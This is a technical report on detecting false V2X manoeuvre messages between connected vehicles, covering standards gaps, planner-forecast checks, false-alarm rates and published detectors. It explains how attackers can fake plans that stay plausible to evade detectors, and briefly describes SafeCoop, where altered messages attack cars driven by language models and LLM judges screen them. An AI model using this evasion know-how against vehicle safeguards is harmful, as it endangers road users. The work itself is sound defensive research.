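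The check depends on B knowing what its sensors can see. V2X is most useful for vehicles hidden behind a truck or around a bend, and a camera's failure to find one of those is no evidence that its message is false. The simulated cars in the lane-change study by Kalogiannis and colleagues could see only 30 metres behind them, so this check could not have tested a request from a car 60 metres back. The radio signal can help when the sender is out of view. ETSI lists signal strength and angle of arrival among the measurements that can contradict a claimed position, and 5GAA notes that these are harder for an attacker to tamper with than a message's content.

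Honest senders can fail the sensor check too. In *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data Can Improve* (2026), satellite positioning error alone produced ghost vehicles in software that merges V2X data with a vehicle's own sensor data, because the software failed to recognise that several noisy tracks belonged to the same car. B's camera would then show a real car, and radio data would place a second one a few metres away, where the camera shows empty road. A strict check would report the sender as a ghost, and loosening it would let attackers lie within the tolerance.

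Even perfect sensors would confirm only that the car exists and is where it claims to be. If a real car asks B for a gap it has no intention of using, every part of the request that B can check by camera will be correct. The same is true in the scenario by Bapp and colleagues, where an infected smartphone agrees to a manoeuvre on the car's behalf without the driver's knowledge.

### Conflict with other messages or other senders

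A receiver can also compare a manoeuvre message with the sender's status messages. The simplest case is again the vehicle's width. A car that reports a width of 2.6 metres in its request and 1.8 metres in its status messages is sending contradictory messages. In the simulations by Gaber and colleagues, 18 of the 76 attacks falsified the length or width in status messages. Collisions stayed at 66, the same as without an attack, but encounters in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding rose from 794 to 861. This 8% rise was in a single simulated scenario and may be chance.

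Comparing the manoeuvre itself with later status messages is more useful. If A announced that it would be in the middle lane by a certain time and its status messages still put it in the right lane, the announcement was wrong. Similarly, in ETSI's examples for hazard warnings, a vehicle that has just reported a sudden drop in traffic speed becomes suspect if its next status message gives a speed above 30 km/h and its hazard lights are off. For a lane change, the contradiction appears only after B has braked. It is also weak evidence of a lie, because honest cars often abandon lane changes that others have agreed to.

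This class can in principle catch the two negotiations for the same gap. ETSI's example is two CAMs that put two vehicles in the same place, and the same logic applies to two planned manoeuvres. But a single receiver has to get both messages, and if the attacker addresses each victim separately, A may not learn of C's agreement. If all cars broadcast their plans, A would receive C's new trajectory and see the conflict before either car moved.

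Other vehicles can also share what they see. In the simulated traffic of *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, an average of 3.4 connected vehicles detected the same object, and after radio losses the receiving car still got messages about it from 2.8 of them. If several cars have a clear view of the place where a ghost is reported and none of them lists it, the receiver has good reason to doubt it. Gaber and colleagues describe an earlier system, MISO-V, that uses neighbours' observations to detect ghosts. In its test at a T-junction, rejecting the ghost changed the receiving car's decision. Fewer observations would be available on roads where few cars have radios.

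Some designs have vehicles vote on whether an event is real. ETSI notes that schemes that confirm events cryptographically need many rounds of communication and don't fit the existing hazard-warning protocol. A lane change leaves little time for voting, since the sender in the simulated protocol gives up after one second without an answer.

Comparing manoeuvre plans with status messages does not catch an attacker whose false messages all agree. The attacker can write 2.6 metres in both types of message and, with several certificates, can also send messages that appear to come from other vehicles and support the claim.

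### A standard without manoeuvre messages

The five classes are general enough for any message type, but a vehicle that caught a false manoeuvre message would have no proper way to report it. Each report concerns one application, which determines the observations the report may contain. The 2026 edition defines these observations for the CAM, the DENM and the BSM (the North American status message), but not for manoeuvre messages.

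There is also a general module for observations that a vehicle cannot link to any particular application. An impossible start time in a manoeuvre request is easy to link to its application, so it doesn't seem to belong in the general module.

The gap already existed in 2022, when Monteuuis and colleagues listed detectors for status messages and hazard warnings as specified and those for manoeuvre messages as missing. ETSI's draft at the time left manoeuvre messages to a future version. Monteuuis and colleagues considered the report format flexible enough to add the detectors later. ETSI published the first edition in January 2023 and the second three years later, but the manoeuvre detectors are still missing. This is understandable in Europe, where the manoeuvre message is unfinished, but SAE International issued its manoeuvre-sharing standard, J3186, in 2023.

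No class mentions the receiver's planner either. The closest thing is the "Mobility Predictor" in an example architecture in the annexes, which estimates how nearby vehicles are moving before their next messages arrive. For a CAM, that means predicting a second or less ahead, while a lane change needs a forecast of five seconds or more. Some hazard-warning checks also compare a warning with the predicted paths of nearby vehicles. A traffic jam warning is doubtful, for instance, if the cars near the sender all appear to be driving on normally.

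A planner check seems a poor fit for the class for the known surroundings, although it could perhaps go there if "knowledge of the local environment" includes a forecast. ETSI defines detectors as identifying messages that are inconsistent with what the vehicle perceives as ground truth, and a forecast is not ground truth. Reports must also contain enough evidence for the misbehaviour authority to verify the observation independently. The authority can look up a lane on a map, but to verify a forecast it would have to know how one manufacturer's software produced it.

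### How researchers have tested the checks

Nearly all published tests use simulated status messages. The best-known collection of these is VeReMi (2018), a public dataset with the false messages labelled. Gaber and colleagues review it along with several later platforms.

| Dataset or platform | Messages | Attacks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeReMi (2018) | Status | 5, all false positions | Comparing detectors on recorded messages |
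| F2MD (2020) | Status | False position and speed, replay, flooding, Sybil | Detection and reporting during a simulation |
| VASP (2023) | Status | 68 | Detection, with two safety applications as targets |
| VeReMi NextGen (2026) | Status | 15 | Comparing detectors on recorded messages |
| Gaber and colleagues (2026) | Status, collective perception, hazard warnings | 76 | Vehicles' reactions to false messages |

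The recorded datasets let every researcher run a detector on the same messages, but they can't show what happens after a detector succeeds or fails, because the recorded vehicles do not react. Gaber and colleagues built their platform so that vehicles do react. Their 76 attacks provide a good deal of evidence about harm, but the researchers did not run a detector and leave that to future work. Their published data record each vehicle's true state next to the messages it sent.

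Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, in *Physics Joins AI* (2025), describe a detector that combines physical rules with a neural network. The rules compare a message with the one before it, and the network looks for irregularities across the last five. Each part gives a verdict Λ, which is 1 for a false message and 0 for a genuine one, and a confidence ν between 0 and 1. The detector adds them up as

s = ν_R(2Λ_R − 1) + ν_A(2Λ_A − 1),

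where R stands for the rules and A for the network, and treats the message as false if s is zero or more. If the rules find a message genuine with a confidence of 0.6 and the network finds it false with 0.8, s is 0.2 and the detector raises a warning. Agreement strengthens the verdict, and in a disagreement the more confident part wins.

Ghiro and colleagues report very good results on VeReMi and in a simulated motorway platoon, where the detector ran while the cars were driving. They also acknowledge weaknesses in VeReMi. It simulates traffic in Luxembourg, so they had to remove absolute positions to keep the network from learning the city's geography. Its cars send one message per second instead of following the rules for when a real car sends a CAM, and this long gap makes the next message harder to predict than it should be.

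In VeReMi's simulations, 30% of the vehicles send false data, which makes detectors look more useful than they would be on the road. If a detector catches 95% of vehicles that send false data and wrongly flags 5% of the others, 89% of its warnings are correct when 30% of vehicles send false data, but only about 2% are correct when one in a thousand does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) still uses the dataset, testing its detector on five VeReMi attacks: three kinds of false position, random speeds and delayed messages.

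Tests outside simulation are rare. IRT SystemX's *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) announces what the French research institute calls the first demonstration of such detection on both a real vehicle and a simulation platform. IRT SystemX worked with Renault Ampere, Eviden and Trialog on a module that checks whether V2X data are plausible and consistent. It combines the evidence using subjective logic, which can represent how uncertain each piece of evidence is. The partners evaluated the module under simulated attacks and in real road conditions. The announcement gives no detection rates and does not name the message types, so it shows that such a module can run in a car but not how well it detects false messages.

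There are also recordings of real V2X traffic, such as the ETSI messages from public roads in *V2AIX* (2024), which describes the manoeuvre message as still in preparation. There seems to be no public dataset of manoeuvre messages, although field trials such as CARMA, the US government's programme for cooperative driving, may have produced some. Kalogiannis and colleagues simulated cars that sent false data in manoeuvre messages, but they measured safety violations and did not test a detector.

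Some of the proposed checks hardly need a dataset. For example, a start time after the end time is always wrong, and a programmer can test that rule in an afternoon. Checks that depend on a threshold do need a dataset, because nobody knows how often honest cars refuse five requests in a row, change their plans abruptly or report a position a few metres from where a camera detects them. Researchers could begin collecting this data now, because open software for ETSI messages already supports the manoeuvre message in the format that Ulm University proposed for ETSI's study. The software is listed on ROS Index, a catalogue of packages for the Robot Operating System, which many research vehicles use.

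## How can a received manoeuvre be compared with the planner's own output?

If a real car requests a gap it does not need, the request will pass every check against a clock, a map or a camera. To question the request, the receiver needs some idea of what the sender would sensibly do next, and the receiver's planning stack already forecasts the movements of nearby vehicles. Monteuuis and colleagues mention checking manoeuvre messages against the planning stack only to name the main weakness, which is that a car cannot rely on this check if an attacker has fooled the stack. Neither they nor the standards describe how the check would work when the stack has not been fooled, so a designer would have to derive a procedure from how planning stacks operate and from older systems that tested status messages.

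A planner check can mean four different comparisons:

- Conflict: does the announced path come too close to the receiver's own trajectory at the same moment?
- Forecast: does the path match the receiver's forecast for the sender?
- Feasibility: can the receiver's planner find a safe trajectory that grants the request?
- Motive: would a sensible planner in the sender's place choose this manoeuvre?

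The conflict and feasibility comparisons assess safety, and their results don't depend on whether the sender is honest. The forecast and motive comparisons assess credibility. A request can be safe to grant but make no sense, and an honest plan can still be dangerous.

### Conflict

ETSI lets each manufacturer decide how close is too close. Its study gives a time to collision of half a second as an example. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

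A conflict between a request and another vehicle's plan is not evidence that the sender is lying, because the conflict is the reason for asking. If A's path through the middle lane were clear, A would change lanes without asking, so a request that conflicts with nobody's plans is unusual.

A conflict means more in an announcement, because ETSI's rules require the trajectory a car is currently driving to be free of conflicts and the car with lower precedence to adapt. An announced path that cuts across B's when B has priority therefore breaks the rules. But ETSI expects honest cars to do this occasionally, since their safety margins differ. A car joining the motorway may accept a time to collision of under one second, while the car already there requires more. If such a conflict persists, both cars must fall back on a safe manoeuvre, typically slowing down.

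### Feasibility

The receiver's planner already makes this comparison when it decides whether to grant a request. On the motorway, B can make room by slowing down or by moving to the left lane, which may require negotiating with C.

Say A has slowed to 25 m/s behind the truck and is 40 metres ahead of B, which is travelling at 30 m/s in the middle lane. A asks to move in front of B. If B does nothing, the gap closes at 5 m/s and is gone after eight seconds. To match A's speed with a gap of g_min left, B has to brake at

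a = (v_B − v_A)² / (2(g₀ − g_min)),

where v_B and v_A are the two speeds and g₀ is the present gap. If B wants to keep 25 metres, which is one second of driving at A's speed, the formula gives 25/30, or 0.83 m/s². B brakes this gently for six seconds and loses 5 m/s, and the gap shrinks from 40 metres to 25 and no further. B can grant the request. A planner that looks only five seconds ahead would brake at 1 m/s² and keep 27.5 metres.

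The braking B needs rises quickly as the starting gap shrinks. With a gap of 30 metres, B would have to brake at 2.5 m/s². With 28 metres, it would have to brake at 4.2 m/s², which is harder than the simulated cars in the lane-change studies would make each other brake.

B should use measured values in this calculation. If A's message gives its speed as 25 m/s but A is driving at 20 m/s, B's gentle braking ends in a collision after about five seconds unless B notices and brakes harder. Radar can measure A's true speed, but the calculation gives the same result whether or not A's driver intends to change lanes.

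### Motive

To compare motives, B runs its planner from A's position. The simulated cars that negotiate lane changes ask for help only if they would benefit and cannot manage alone, and B can estimate from outside whether both are true of A. With a truck ahead travelling at 22 m/s, A would clearly benefit. If the road ahead of A is empty, or the lane beside it has plenty of room, the request is hard to explain.

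ETSI's cooperation costs, which run from −1 to +1, offer a way to put a number on this. ETSI suggests calculating the best trajectory as if the other vehicles did not exist, and B could do the same on A's behalf. The simplest formula would be linear:

cost = −1 + 2(J − J_best) / (J_max − J_best).

J is the planner's internal cost for the trajectory being assessed, and the other two values are the internal costs at the ends of the scale, −1 and +1. Suppose B's planner, working from A's position, gives 10 for an empty road, 70 for the greatest effort, 50 for staying behind the truck and 16 for the requested lane change. On the scale, the lane change then has a cost of −0.8 and staying has a cost of +0.33, so A has a strong motive to change lanes. If the two costs were equal, B would have reason to question the request. Because A's manufacturer weighs comfort and time differently, B can rely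 on the order of the costs but not on their exact values.

The motive comparison is the weakest of the four because B doesn't know A's route. If A is about to leave at the next exit, it may request a gap that would otherwise make no sense. ETSI lists the route, the vehicle's physical capabilities and individual comfort preferences among the things an observer cannot see.

B should also not assume that A will ask the nearest car. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, simulated cars that turned to the next vehicle back if the one immediately behind in the target lane could not open a gap. Between 20% and 30% of the negotiations went to that second vehicle. A check that treated skipping the nearest car as suspicious would have flagged all of those honest requests.

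### Which comparison suits which message

| Message | Conflict | Forecast | Feasibility | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Shows whether the receiver must react | Main test of credibility | Shows how the receiver can react | Helps to explain a surprising plan |
| Request | Normal | Suits only the plan that the sender will follow without help | Decides whether the receiver can grant it | Main test of credibility |
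| Acceptance | Must have disappeared | Mismatch is normal at first | Can the partner do what it promises? | Weak, because courtesy varies |

An announcement is a plain prediction by the sender about itself, so B can hold it against its own forecast.

A request means that A will move over if B makes room. B's forecast, made without A's message, will probably keep A behind the truck because B is in the way. If B treated that mismatch as evidence against A, it would distrust every honest request. B can still compare its forecast with the plan that A will follow without help, which A broadcasts alongside the request in ETSI's design. B could also run the forecast again with its own car slowing down, to see whether A would then be likely to take the gap. This second run is close to the motive comparison.

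When B accepts A's request, A must decide whether to move. If B accepts by broadcasting a new trajectory, A tests whether that trajectory still conflicts with the path A requested. The new trajectory should contradict A's earlier forecast, which had B continuing at 30 m/s. A can then test whether B does as promised. After two seconds of braking at 0.83 m/s², B should be travelling at 28.3 m/s, a difference that A's radar can measure if it reaches far enough back. ETSI has A confirm with its own sensors that the gap exists before moving, and treats B's status messages as implicit confirmation that B is carrying out the plan.

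### A forecast made without the message

B needs a forecast made without A's plan, because one that already includes the plan will agree with it. In the tests reported in *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, each car sent a trajectory of 32 points every 0.05 seconds and the receiving controller used it directly, leaving nothing to compare it with. Making an independent forecast uses up part of the computing time that shared plans were supposed to save. Monteuuis and colleagues count it as a benefit that a car no longer needs to estimate every neighbour's trajectory itself.

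The independent forecast that needs the least computation assumes that A will hold its present speed, like the baseline in the intent-sharing study by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues. A car could use a forecast built on shared plans to drive and check messages against this simpler one.

Neural networks give better forecasts. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) names DeMo++, SEPT, FutureNet-LOF and QCNet as the state of the art. These models, mostly built on the Transformer architecture, learn from large collections of recorded traffic to predict a vehicle's movement from its past behaviour and its interactions with other vehicles. In their basic form they do not use announced plans. If B's software overwrites the network's forecast with A's plan, the designer only has to keep a copy of the original forecast. If the network takes plans as an input, B has to run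 it again without A's plan, and the designer has to train it to handle the missing input.

The forecast must exclude A's earlier plans as well as its latest message, or an attacker could bias it by announcing the same false manoeuvre several times. A false plan can also affect the forecast through other cars' behaviour. If C has already slowed down to make room for A, a network that models interactions may predict from C's braking that A is about to move.

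A's status messages are harder to leave out of the forecast. B can build the forecast from its own radar and cameras when A is in plain view, but when A is behind a truck, B may have only A's reports of where it has been. A careful attacker can then invent a history that leads up to the invented plan, so the comparison tests only whether the reported history and plan are consistent. This still catches faults and careless attackers, but B should record that the forecast relied on A's data.

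Even honest V2X data can make a forecast worse. *Mind the Noise* (2026) tested DeMo++, a forecasting network, on positions with increasing errors of the kind that V2X messages introduce, and the network's accuracy fell rapidly as the errors grew. By comparison, the test put the error of the vehicle's own sensors at no more than 0.2 metres (one standard deviation), even for an object 200 metres away.

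### The check, step by step

B does not have long for any of this. In the simulations of *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, A gives up after 500 milliseconds without an answer. A workable order would be:

1. Run the simple checks on values, map and sensors, and drop messages that fail them.
2. Match the sender to an object that B's own sensors are tracking. If there is none, note that the forecast depends on the sender's messages.
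3. Fetch the forecast for the sender that was made without any of its plans.
4. Convert the plan and the forecast to the same lane-based coordinates and the same clock. If the message arrived late, skip the points that have already passed.
5. Compare the claimed path with B's own trajectory and note when any conflict begins.
6. For an announcement, calculate the distance between the claimed and forecast positions. For a request, look for a safe trajectory that grants it, then test the motive. For an acceptance, verify that the conflict has gone and watch for the promised movement.
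7. Report safety and credibility as two separate results.

One combined score would hide the difference between a request that B cannot grant and one that B has reason to disbelieve.

The distance in step 6 has to take account of how sure the forecast is. Ten metres is a large discrepancy one second ahead and a small one five seconds ahead, because a forecast's uncertainty grows with time. The usual measure, which statisticians call the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

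d² = (c − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (c − m).

Here c is the claimed position at a given moment, m is the forecast position, and S is the forecast's covariance matrix, which describes how far the true position is likely to stray and in which directions. If errors along the lane and across it are independent, the formula reduces to

d² = (Δs/σ_s)² + (Δl/σ_l)²,

where Δs and Δl are the differences along and across the lane and the σs are the standard deviations. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution, d² would exceed 9.21 for only 1% of honest plans, which makes 9.21 a natural first threshold.

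Suppose B forecasts that A will cover 75 metres in the next three seconds, with a standard deviation of 4.5 metres. This forecast assumes that A drives at a constant 25 m/s and that B's estimate of A's acceleration is uncertain by about 1 m/s². A then sends a plan to cover 95 metres in the same lane. The difference of 20 metres is 4.4 standard deviations, which gives a d² of 19.8, well above the threshold. To cover that distance, A would have to accelerate at 4.4 m/s² for the whole three seconds. A fast car can do that, so a rule that rejects only physically impossible movement could accept the plan. A plan to cover 88 metres, which is 2.9 standard deviations from the forecast, would pass the forecast comparison as well.

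B should not add up d² over all the points in a plan as if they were independent, because a car that is ten metres ahead of its forecast after 3 seconds will also be ahead after 3.1 seconds. B could take one point per second and compare the largest d² with a slightly higher threshold than it would use for a single point, since each extra point is another chance for a genuine plan to exceed it.

Status messages include accuracy values for position and speed, which B can add to S as the sender's uncertainty. This is sensible for an honest sender with poor satellite reception, but an attacker could claim very poor accuracy and shrink d² to almost nothing. B would therefore need to cap the inaccuracy it accepts.

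### Forecasts with several possible futures

A single forecast position works badly for lane changes. If B forecasts that A will stay behind the truck, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres across the lane, an announced move of 3.7 metres to the left is more than nine standard deviations from the forecast. B would then reject an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre. Averaging the positions for staying and overtaking would be worse, because it would put A on the lane marking.

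Current forecasting models therefore give several possible futures with a confidence score for each. DeMo++ gives six in the *Mind the Noise* test. B can compare the claim with every one of them:

D = min over k of (d_k² − 2 ln p_k),

where d_k² is the squared distance to future k and p_k is that future's probability. The second term is a penalty for unlikely futures. In a full statistical treatment, the bracket would also include the term ln det S_k, so that a very vague future does not win just by being vague.

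Suppose the forecast gives A a 60% chance of staying behind the truck and a 38% chance of moving to the middle lane, 3.5 metres to the left with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The announced 3.7 metres is 0.4 standard deviations from the forecast middle-lane position, so D is 0.16 + 1.94 = 2.1 and the plan passes easily. If the forecast gave the lane change a probability of 1%, the penalty alone would be 9.21, so D would equal the threshold even if the announced position matched the forecast exactly.

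In the *Mind the Noise* test, the future with the highest confidence was often the least accurate when V2X errors were large. B should therefore never compare the claim with that future alone, and it should reduce the penalty when the sender's past positions come mainly from radio messages.

Some plans give a range instead of exact positions. In the example from Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023), a speed range of 22 to 25 m/s puts the sender 110 to 125 metres further on after five seconds. B would record no discrepancy if its forecast lies inside that range, and would otherwise measure the distance from its forecast to the nearest edge. This method is fair to honest senders, but it favours vague plans. A promise to drive between 15 and 35 m/s can hardly ever be wrong, and B learns almost nothing from it.

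### MARV-X

Checking status messages against a forecast is an old idea. The *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) describes systems that track each sender with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving object's state from noisy data, and compare every new position with the predicted one. Other systems replaced the generic vehicle model with an accurate model of the vehicle's dynamics. All of these systems work better when the receiver can link a sender's changing pseudonyms to one another.

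*MARV-X*, a 2013 paper by Firl, Stübing and colleagues, describes the system that came closest to a planner check. The system ran in the test cars of simTD, a German field trial. Its Kalman filter assumed constant velocity because status messages gave no acceleration. The system accepted a new message if it differed from the filter's prediction by less than a threshold. The filter's error stayed within an acceptable 1.5 metres in more than 95% of ordinary driving, but a sudden lane change produced errors of up to 3 metres. To avoid rejecting honest messages, the researchers initially had to set the threshold at 3 to 5 metres.

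MARV-X then added a second step that recognises manoeuvres using hidden Markov models. These models treat measurements as the product of hidden stages, here the stages of a driving manoeuvre. The researchers trained separate models for following, overtaking and flanking on the distances, relative speed and relative acceleration between two vehicles. When a message differed from the prediction by more than the threshold, the system ran the models. If they indicated a lane change or hard braking, it reran the prediction with more weight on the received data, and rejected the message only if the discrepancy was still too large.

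Two ratios produced these indications. The first divides the probability that the car is overtaking by the probability that it is following, and a high value points to a lane change before the car has moved sideways. The second resembles a comparison of motives. It compares the probability of overtaking, judged only from how the car approaches the one ahead, with the same probability once the free space in the next lane is included. A high value means the driver wants to overtake but has no room, and will probably have to brake.

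The researchers recorded more than 100 overtaking and 100 braking manoeuvres on real roads with three cars. Recognition accuracy stayed above 90% when 30% of the messages were lost, and the threshold for lane changes could be lowered to 1 metre. The Kalman stage took 2.7 milliseconds on average and manoeuvre recognition took another 1 to 4 milliseconds, well within a half-second negotiation.

Firl and colleagues measured how often the system would reject honest messages, but not how many false ones it would miss. They argued that this depends on the attacker, and that nobody can detect an attacker whose invented movement fits the scene perfectly. MARV-X also looked ahead only to the next status message, at most a second away, and used manoeuvre recognition to justify accepting a surprising message. With manoeuvre messages, a car could use the same models to question a message instead. If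 A announces a lane change but the ratio for overtaking stays low, B has a reason to doubt A.

### Models of platoon manoeuvres

When a new car joins the middle of a platoon, the cars behind it have to fall back. In *Attack Impact and Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Platoons*, Kalogiannis, Khodaei and colleagues (2022) tested an existing Kalman-filter detector in simulated platoons and found that it raised a false alarm at every manoeuvre because it could not distinguish manoeuvres from attacks.

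Their own detector has separate hidden Markov models for steady driving, joining in the middle and leaving, trained for each of four control systems at four speeds. Each car feeds the models the distance and relative speed between itself and the car ahead over the last one to nine seconds. In one variant, the detector first decides which manoeuvre is under way and then measures how far the last second of data departs from that manoeuvre's normal course. In another, it compares the data with all three models and reports an attack if even the smallest discrepancy is above a threshold.

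The detector reached an F1 score of about 87%. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The attackers falsified their position, speed or acceleration, sometimes in small steps that kept the values consistent. The tests were simulated, with a platoon of six cars on a straight road and sometimes a seventh joining.

A lane change can usefully be checked by comparing a car's movement with the manoeuvre it is supposed to be performing. Once B has accepted, A needs to compare B's movement with a model of how cars open a gap, not with a forecast of B driving on as before. The platoon detector produces a result only while the manoeuvre is under way, so A could use it to decide not to move over, but B could not use it beforehand to check whether A's request was genuine.

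### Patents and recent implementations

Qualcomm's patent *Misbehavior detection in a vehicle-to-everything (V2X) maneuver coordination message* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2024) describes a vehicle that tests a received manoeuvre message for misbehaviour and acts on the result. It also describes a computer in the network that checks manoeuvre messages from several vehicles for inconsistencies between them. Such a computer could detect that an attacker has invited A and C into the same gap, which neither car can detect alone. The patent's abstract doesn't mention comparing messages with the receiver's planner. A related Qualcomm application, *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Misbehavior Detection Using a Local Dynamic Map Data Model* (Whyte, Chen and colleagues, 2022), compares messages with the car's stored map of its surroundings.

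Cooperative driving research already includes a working feasibility comparison, but it isn't designed to detect false messages. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* presents a motorway autopilot that receives a neighbouring vehicle's intention to cut in, in ETSI's message format, and slows down to open a safe gap.

The recent method most similar to the credibility comparisons is the defence that Gao and colleagues built for SafeCoop, their simulation of cars driven by language models. One language model looks for harmful content in a message. Another compares the message with what the receiving car perceives. A third compares the message with those of all the other cars, with the receiver's own observations and message, and with what the sender reported a moment earlier. Each model gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the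 system rejects the sender if the average is above 2.5.

The defence raised the driving score under altered messages by 21 points, recovering most of the loss from the attack. Detection was weaker, with an F1 score of at most 67%. Because a car's message includes its intentions, comparing messages could expose two cars that plan to use the same space, but Gao and colleagues do not compare a sender's intentions with a forecast of its movement. The simulator also waited for every model to respond before continuing, so the results do not show whether such a defence could finish within the half second that a negotiation allows.

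## Can the comparison tell a lie from an honest but unexpected plan?

A planner check treats a large difference between a received plan and the receiver's own forecast as a reason for doubt. But vehicles share plans because forecasts are often wrong. The receiver learns nothing from a plan that matches its forecast exactly, so the check is most likely to reject the plans most worth sending.

### How often honest traffic defies a forecast

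Molina-Masegosa and colleagues compared constant-speed guesses with shared plans in a simulation that gives an idea of how often this happens. A car that guessed did so only for its nearest neighbours, while a car with shared plans knew almost exactly how vehicles up to 500 metres ahead would move. In a second scenario, a stationary vehicle stood in the right lane, so traffic had to move over.

| Vehicles per km per lane | Prediction | Success, clear road | Success, blocked lane | Failures per vehicle and hour, clear road |
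|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Constant speed | 57% | 55% | 3.1 |
| 15 | Shared plans | 85% | 85% | 0.7 |
| 25 | Constant speed | 41% | 47% | 5.2 |
| 25 | Shared plans | 79% | 79% | 1.6 |

Assuming constant acceleration gave similar results to assuming constant speed. Nearly all failures came after both cars had agreed, mostly because traffic did not develop as the requesting car had predicted.

Every car in this simulation was honest, yet roughly half of the agreed lane changes failed because of predictions that assumed constant speed. A planner check that used constant speed, the independent forecast that takes the least computation, would probably flag many true plans as suspect. The simulation doesn't show how many, because Molina-Masegosa and colleagues counted failed lane changes and did not measure how far the forecasts were from the plans. A neural network would forecast better, but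 it would also lack the other driver's route.

Experiments with real cars show how useful a single unexpected plan can be. In *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024), a driver waited at a standstill on a Michigan test track, ready to merge in front of a car approaching at 13.4 m/s. Software in the waiting car sounded a warning as soon as merging ahead might no longer be safe. When the approaching car sent only status messages, the software had to allow for anything that car could physically do. Intent messages narrowed this to the range of speeds and accelerations the car had announced for the next ten seconds.

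In some runs the approaching car held its speed by cruise control, and in others its driver slowed down. The two looked alike at the start, so with status messages alone the warning would have come after 2.7 seconds for the car on cruise control and 2.8 seconds for the one that slowed down. Intent messages delayed these warnings to 3.4 and 5.0 seconds. The waiting driver gained more time from the plan that was harder to guess, 2.2 seconds compared with 0.7.

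The plan to slow down is therefore the one worth faking. In theory, the software never misses a conflict, because it assumes the worst behaviour that the announced limits allow, but this guarantee fails if the limits are false. A car that announced it would slow down and then held its speed could delay the warning until the gap was too small.

### Tolerance widens with time

The further ahead B looks, the larger the difference it has to accept between an honest plan and its forecast. If B is unsure of A's acceleration by a standard deviation σ_a, and the error stays the same for the whole forecast, the standard deviation of A's position after t seconds is

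σ(t) = ½ σ_a t².

The table uses an illustrative σ_a of 1 m/s² and a limit of three standard deviations. If forecast errors were normally distributed, about 0.3% of honest plans would exceed that limit.

| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation | Largest difference accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 2 m | 6 m |
| 3 | 4.5 m | 13.5 m |
| 4 | 8 m | 24 m |
| 5 | 12.5 m | 37.5 m |

In the earlier example, A was 40 metres ahead of B when it asked for room. At five seconds, the check accepts position errors almost as large as that gap.

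The result depends on how the forecast error changes over time. If the error in A's acceleration took a new random value every second, the errors would partly cancel out, and the standard deviation at five seconds would be about 6.4 metres. B could then set its limit at 19 metres, which is better but still about four car lengths.

B could also set a stricter limit and accept more false alarms. In the table's example, it would need a limit of 1.6 standard deviations to catch a claim that is 20 metres off at five seconds, and would then reject 11% of honest plans. The same 20 metres at two seconds is ten standard deviations, so B would catch it easily.

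An attacker who knows this will keep the first two seconds of a plan true and falsify the end. A lane change suits this attack well because a car normally requests the gap several seconds before it moves over.

The tolerance across the road doesn't widen in the same way, because cars mostly keep to lanes. Here the forecast's probabilities matter more. Any lane change that is reasonably likely under the forecast will pass the distance test from the previous section, and a lane change is likely when A is stuck behind a slow truck. So B's forecast is least useful for detecting a false request in the situation where honest cars make most of their requests.

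### Most alarms would be false

Like the detectors tested on VeReMi, a planner check would look much worse on real roads, where false messages are probably rare. Suppose one manoeuvre message in 10,000 is false, and the check catches 95% of false messages and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. Out of a million messages, 100 are false and the check catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 true ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct.

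An alarm still raises the probability that the message is false, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. For half of the alarms to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 true messages.

No one has measured any of these three rates for manoeuvre messages. The number of false alarms also depends heavily on which messages B checks. In the simulation by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, with dense traffic and shared plans, each car made about eight requests per hour, so it also received about eight on average. Real cars might receive more, because the simulation allowed only one negotiation at a time within 500 metres. If B checked only those eight requests per hour, with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly doubt one request in about 13 hours of driving. It would receive a false request about once in 1,300 hours.

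At the same density, about 60 vehicles are within 200 metres of B, counting both directions. If each broadcasts its plan once a second, B receives 216,000 plans an hour. Checking them all would raise 2,160 false alarms an hour, or 36 a minute. B therefore has good reason to run the full check only on messages that ask it to do something.

Another common remedy is to wait for a second alarm before acting. If two alarms about true messages were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%, detection would fall only from 95% to 90%, and almost half of the remaining alarms would be real. This works for random errors, such as a sensor that briefly loses track of a car. It works much less well for plans, because an honest but unexpected plan can keep triggering alarms. If A is about to leave at the next exit and B has forecast that it will drive on, every plan A sends will disagree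 with the forecast in the same way, so the later alarms would give B no more evidence than the first.

### An attacker that stays plausible

The calculation above assumed that the check catches 95% of false messages. An attacker who knows how the check works can lower that figure. The best-documented example is SixPack v2, an attack that researchers at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia published in 2022. It uses status messages, but its method would also suit false plans. *Local misbehavior detection algorithm* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attack works.

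The attacker is a real car with another car behind it. It drives on normally while sending messages that report emergency braking, so the reported car falls behind the real one. The attacker can't immediately go back to reporting its true position, because even a simple consistency check would detect the jump. It calculates a believable path on which the reported car gradually catches up with the real one, and then sends true messages again. The first version of SixPack produced some paths that no car could drive, and the second reconstructs a more realistic path.

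The researchers tested both versions against F2MD, a widely used framework that checks messages for implausible and inconsistent content. F2MD detected about 80% of the false messages from the first version and about 40% of those from the second. Only 32% of its alarms were correct for the first version, and 19% for the second.

The Modena group's own defence ignores whether the messages are consistent and compares them with what the receiver's sensors see:

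1. The receiver discards messages whose claimed position is outside its sensor range.
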